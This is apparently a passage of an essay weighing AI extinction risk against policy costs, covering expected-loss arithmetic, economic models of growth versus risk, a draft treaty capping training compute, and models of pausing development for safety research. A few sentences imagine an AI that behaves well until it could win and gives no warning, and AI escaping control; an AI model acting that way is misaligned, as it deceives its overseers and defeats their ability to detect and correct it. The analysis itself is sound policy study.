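The 5% is only the middle of a large set of researchers' guesses, and a critic may think the evidence supports a far lower figure. But the critic's estimate would have to be drastically lower to make the expected loss negligible. Even at 0.01%, which is 500 times lower, the expected loss would be 800,000 deaths.

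Pascal's problem is more serious when we judge one person's contribution. Suppose a researcher's career lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100 million. That saves 80 lives on average, but the career will almost certainly make no difference. Much ordinary safety work is similar. Most lift inspections don't prevent a death, but a city that abolished them would have more accidents, so it makes sense to judge the inspections together.

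### Unlikely and uncertain

A related objection is that nobody can model extinction by AI, so people should give it very little weight. Bengio answers that an uncertain scenario isn't necessarily unlikely. Its details can be unclear even though it is plausible overall, and calling it unlikely requires a good reason to give it a low probability. He thinks people should work on clarifying the details of such a scenario rather than dismiss it.

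Suppose people think building superintelligence is equally likely to carry a 20% risk of extinction or almost none, so their overall estimate is about 10%. Suppose also that giving up superintelligence would be 5% as bad as extinction. If they had to choose at once, they should give it up, because a certain loss 5% as bad as extinction is better than a 10% chance of extinction.

If research could first tell them which case they were in, they would give up superintelligence only in the dangerous case. Their average loss would then be half of 5%, or 2.5%, so the research would be worth up to 2.5% of everything at stake. If they had known that the risk was exactly 10%, this research would have been useless. It helps because they don't know which case they are in, and only if it gives them an answer before somebody builds the system.

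Bengio points out that governments can require licences, audits and tests of what an AI system can do before they know its design, just as rules on dangerous biological agents can apply without specifying the exact pathogen. He accepts that it's hard to regulate something that doesn't exist yet. Some people would rather wait until they understand the technology, since nobody could have written rules for aircraft before the Wright brothers flew. But legislation takes years, so a government that waited for certainty might finish its rules too late.

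### What growth is worth

Economists have tried to calculate how much extinction risk would be worth taking for faster growth. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when people should continue rapid AI progress and when they should stop. The figures below come from Jones's earlier working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023).

In his simplest model, people choose how many years to use a powerful AI. Each year it makes consumption grow at a rate g, perhaps 10%, and has a probability δ of killing everyone. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. People should carry on as long as

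g > δ × v

Jones sets v at 6 for Americans today because average consumption is about $40,000 and a year of life is worth about $250,000, according to estimates based on what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, the 10% gain is larger than the 6% loss, so Americans should use the AI. As they get richer, v rises because extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. They should stop when v reaches 10.

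How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called relative risk aversion. If it is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. If it is above 1, well-being approaches a ceiling.

| Risk aversion | Years of using the AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
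| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the loss is 12% and people shouldn't use the AI at all, whichever row is right. Jones made up both risks for illustration. Because doubling the risk changes the answer from 40 years of use to none, the model provides little guidance without a reliable value for δ.

He also considers an AI that poses a one-time risk of extinction at the start but could lengthen people's lives. With a risk aversion of 2, people should accept a 4.9% risk of extinction in exchange for 10% growth, and only 7.1% for infinite consumption, because well-being has a ceiling. But if the AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, they should accept 29%, because longer life isn't subject to the same diminishing returns as wealth. The medical benefits are therefore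 a much better reason to take risks than economic growth.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a stricter conclusion. They compare a world without an AI takeover, where consumption grows 1.75% a year, with a gamble on an AI that takes over. If the AI's goals match human interests, growth rises to 30% a year. If they don't, everyone dies immediately. With a risk aversion of 1.5 and a 3% discount rate (well-being counts about 3% less for each year it is delayed), they find the gamble worthwhile only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. With a risk aversion of 1, that threshold rises to about 45%.

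The ceiling on well-being explains part of this huge difference. The rest comes from how close to the ceiling people already are. Growiec and Prettner's results fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 times the level at which, in their model, life is no better than death. With a risk aversion of 1.5, the share of the maximum well-being that people already have is

1 − 1/√47,000 ≈ 99.5%

Growth could therefore add at most another 0.5%, which would justify hardly any risk. Jones bases his model on how much people value their own survival, which implies that they already have about 86% of the maximum when risk aversion is 2. With that risk aversion and 10% growth, he would accept a risk several thousand times as high as Growiec and Prettner would. So 0.28% is not a scientifically established safety limit.

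Their estimates of what safety is worth depend less on this assumption. Even with a risk aversion of 1, they calculate that people should give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the share would be about 80%. This is less extreme than it sounds because consumption in this scenario grows so fast that people would be back at their starting level in about seven years. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. That conclusion would still follow if the right share were much smaller.

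In both models, the choice is between taking the gamble and refusing it. As Jones acknowledges, people might instead delay the AI while they make it safer. The models also add up everyone's interests, which hides disagreements between people. Someone very poor would gain more from growth and might reasonably accept a risk that a rich person would refuse. In practice, a few company heads and politicians may decide, and Growiec and Prettner suspect that such people are unusually willing to gamble.

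### How policy changes with the probability

A policy can't remove more risk than there is, so the probability a person assigns to a disaster limits how much they should be willing to sacrifice for the policy. The table assumes that the disaster is extinction.

| Chance of extinction if somebody builds superintelligence soon | Most lives a perfect policy could save, on average | Policy it tends to support |
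|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7.6 billion | A ban until much better methods exist |
| 10% | 800 million | Slower development, with pauses when something goes wrong |
| 0.1% | 8 million | General resilience |

Suppose a policy would cause 50 million deaths by delaying new medicines. If there is a 10% risk that superintelligence kills everyone, and the policy halves that risk, it is still worth adopting because it would save 400 million lives on average. If the risk is only 0.1%, the policy would cause more deaths than it prevented on average, even if it removed the risk entirely.

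The most detailed proposal for a ban comes from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) presents a draft treaty in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt dangerous AI development, perhaps for decades. People could keep using existing AI. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 500 times the upper limit.

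Inspectors would have to know where the chips are. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The coalition would also ban some research, since better algorithms could produce a more dangerous AI from the same amount of computing. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

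They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, so their case doesn't depend on near-certainty. They point out that governments impose strict rules on nuclear power and other industries for risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. This is a strong argument for making sacrifices to reduce the risk. But it doesn't show that a ban is better than slower development, because people who agree that the risk is 10% may disagree about what would reduce it.

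Why a person expects catastrophe therefore matters as well as how likely they think it is. Someone who thinks present methods can't produce a safe superintelligence will see little use in applying them more slowly, but someone who thinks developers are mainly short of time will want to give them more. Amodei argued for giving them more time in his September 2026 essay. According to the summary in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), he argued that slowing the growth of AI's abilities could give researchers another year or two to work on alignment, study what happens inside models and test them.

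### How much safety a delay could buy

Gan, an economist, modelled this kind of pacing in November 2026. He took his main numbers from the AI Futures Project, including a 75% chance, used in a worked example, that people irreversibly lose control of AI if development goes ahead at full speed. These numbers are judgments, and his results follow from them, so the results can't confirm them.

One proposal he examines would allow each company to cause at most a 1% risk of catastrophe a month, as judged by outside assessors. This is less strict than it sounds. Monthly risks add up, and a company at the limit for 30 months would create a total risk of

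1 − e^(−0.01 × 30) ≈ 26%

If three companies did so and their risks were independent, the total would be 59%.

The regulator in Gan's model also promises that no advance will arrive more than a year late, because a rival could catch up in about that time. To meet the monthly limit, safety research has to make the final AI about 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger almost six times. If the company put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and all of them about 17 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so with the year of delay it can last at most 30. So if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits, and people would have to accept more risk or a longer delay.

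He finds that doing the safety research first can work well. The company stops developing stronger AI and puts all its computing power into safety, then follows its original development plan after a delay. Its computing power quadruples in a year, so after a year's delay, work that would have taken half its computers at the start takes only an eighth. It can use the rest for more safety research.

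Gan calculates an 8% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, even at the lowest productivity for which one version of this plan keeps both promises. Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all the value from the first two. Somebody would also have to enforce the plan, because it requires the company not to use its extra computers to race ahead once the pause ended.

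A pause in training stronger AI doesn't help much if the company spends it only on serving customers. People keep using the existing AI during the pause, which carries its own risk. A pause also doesn't help much if safety research turns out to be unproductive. Amodei thinks current AI has made that research much more productive than it was a few years ago, but nobody has measured how much the research lowers the chance of catastrophe.

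Companies' pauses in 2026 were narrower. OpenAI paused some of its training, and Anthropic paused its hacking tests. OpenAI also has a new rule that works as a conditional pause, under which staff must stop after a severe alert unless they can quickly show it is false. Rules like this disrupt little when nothing goes wrong, so even someone who thinks catastrophe is fairly unlikely can support them. They also put the burden of proof on the people who want to continue.

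But a conditional pause works only if the warning comes in time. OpenAI's staff missed several warnings before the attack, and an AI that behaved well until it could win might give no warning. Someone who expects that kind of AI has a reason to prefer a limit that applies before anything goes wrong.

People who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely can still support measures that would be useful without one. Bengio suggests detecting new pathogens, improving cybersecurity, tracking fraud and making it harder to order synthetic biological products without registering as a trusted customer. These would help against natural epidemics and human criminals even if no AI ever escaped control. They would also be worthwhile to people who think catastrophe is more likely, but someone who expects a superintelligence to overcome any defence wouldn't consider them enough.

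### The case against heavy restriction

A government that controls the most powerful AI, or decides who may have it, gains great power over everyone else. Some people fear that governments would use the danger of extinction as an excuse for constant surveillance, with AI monitoring every keyboard. Enforcing the draft treaty would take inspections, intelligence work and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty could open some routes to authoritarian rule, though they think the present course carries a greater risk of it. They also accept that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and risking that inspectors learn secrets.

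These dangers belong in the same calculation as the danger from AI. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe on many definitions. If a ban lowered the risk from AI by five percentage points but raised the risk of such a dictatorship by two, the total risk would fall by only three points. If those numbers were reversed, the ban would raise the total risk by three points.

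Bengio agrees this danger is real. He thinks an authoritarian government would also handle AI badly, because nobody could correct its mistakes and its leaders might wrongly believe they would be safe if something went wrong. He wants democratic oversight, with many different people involved in decisions, and would eventually have international organisations control the most powerful systems. That would reduce the power of any one government or company, but a few institutions would still have enormous power, and the rest of the world would need a way to remove the people who ran them.

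Another objection is that restrictions would leave people with fewer good AIs to defend them against a bad one. Bengio would restrict only superhuman systems that their developers can't show to be safe. That answers the objection if developers can tell which systems are safe. If they can't, the rule could deny people useful defences for years, but the alternative would be to depend on AIs that might themselves be dangerous.

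Delaying medical progress also does harm, as the earlier calculation showed. Bengio thinks it would be better to find a cure for cancer somewhat later than to risk everyone's life for it. Whether that is right depends on how long the delay lasts and what people achieve with it. A one-year delay that lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point can be justified even on the most generous estimate of the lost benefits, but a ten-year delay that achieves the same reduction might not be.

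### When the probability depends on what people do

Bengio thinks laws and treaties could lower the risk from superintelligence, and that even a partial reduction would be worth having. He accepts that most of the science needed to build superintelligence may already exist, but disagrees with people who think restriction is pointless because somebody will build it anyway. He notes that climate activists have good reason to despair but carry on because they can still reduce future harm.

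Nielsen's objection to a single "probability of doom" applies to this fatalism too. Suppose there is an even chance that governments will restrict AI effectively, and that the risk of catastrophe is 5% if they do and 35% if they don't. Then

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 35% = 20%

A forecaster can correctly report a 20% risk before governments decide, but in this example the risk won't be 20% once they have decided. It differs by 30 percentage points depending on their decision. Someone who does nothing because they treat the 20% as fixed makes the worse outcome more likely.

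A company can reasonably reply that it can't make that decision alone. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he believed the race would happen without him. He may have been right, but if every developer reasons this way, they will all keep racing even if each would prefer to stop.

Bengio thinks a treaty would need a shared interest in avoiding disaster and a way to check compliance. Software is easy to hide, so he suggests building controls into the specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. This might fail if someone learned to train powerful AI with far less computing power. But as long as training takes thousands of these chips, inspectors could give each government some evidence that its rival had stopped, and therefore less reason to assume that the race was inevitable.
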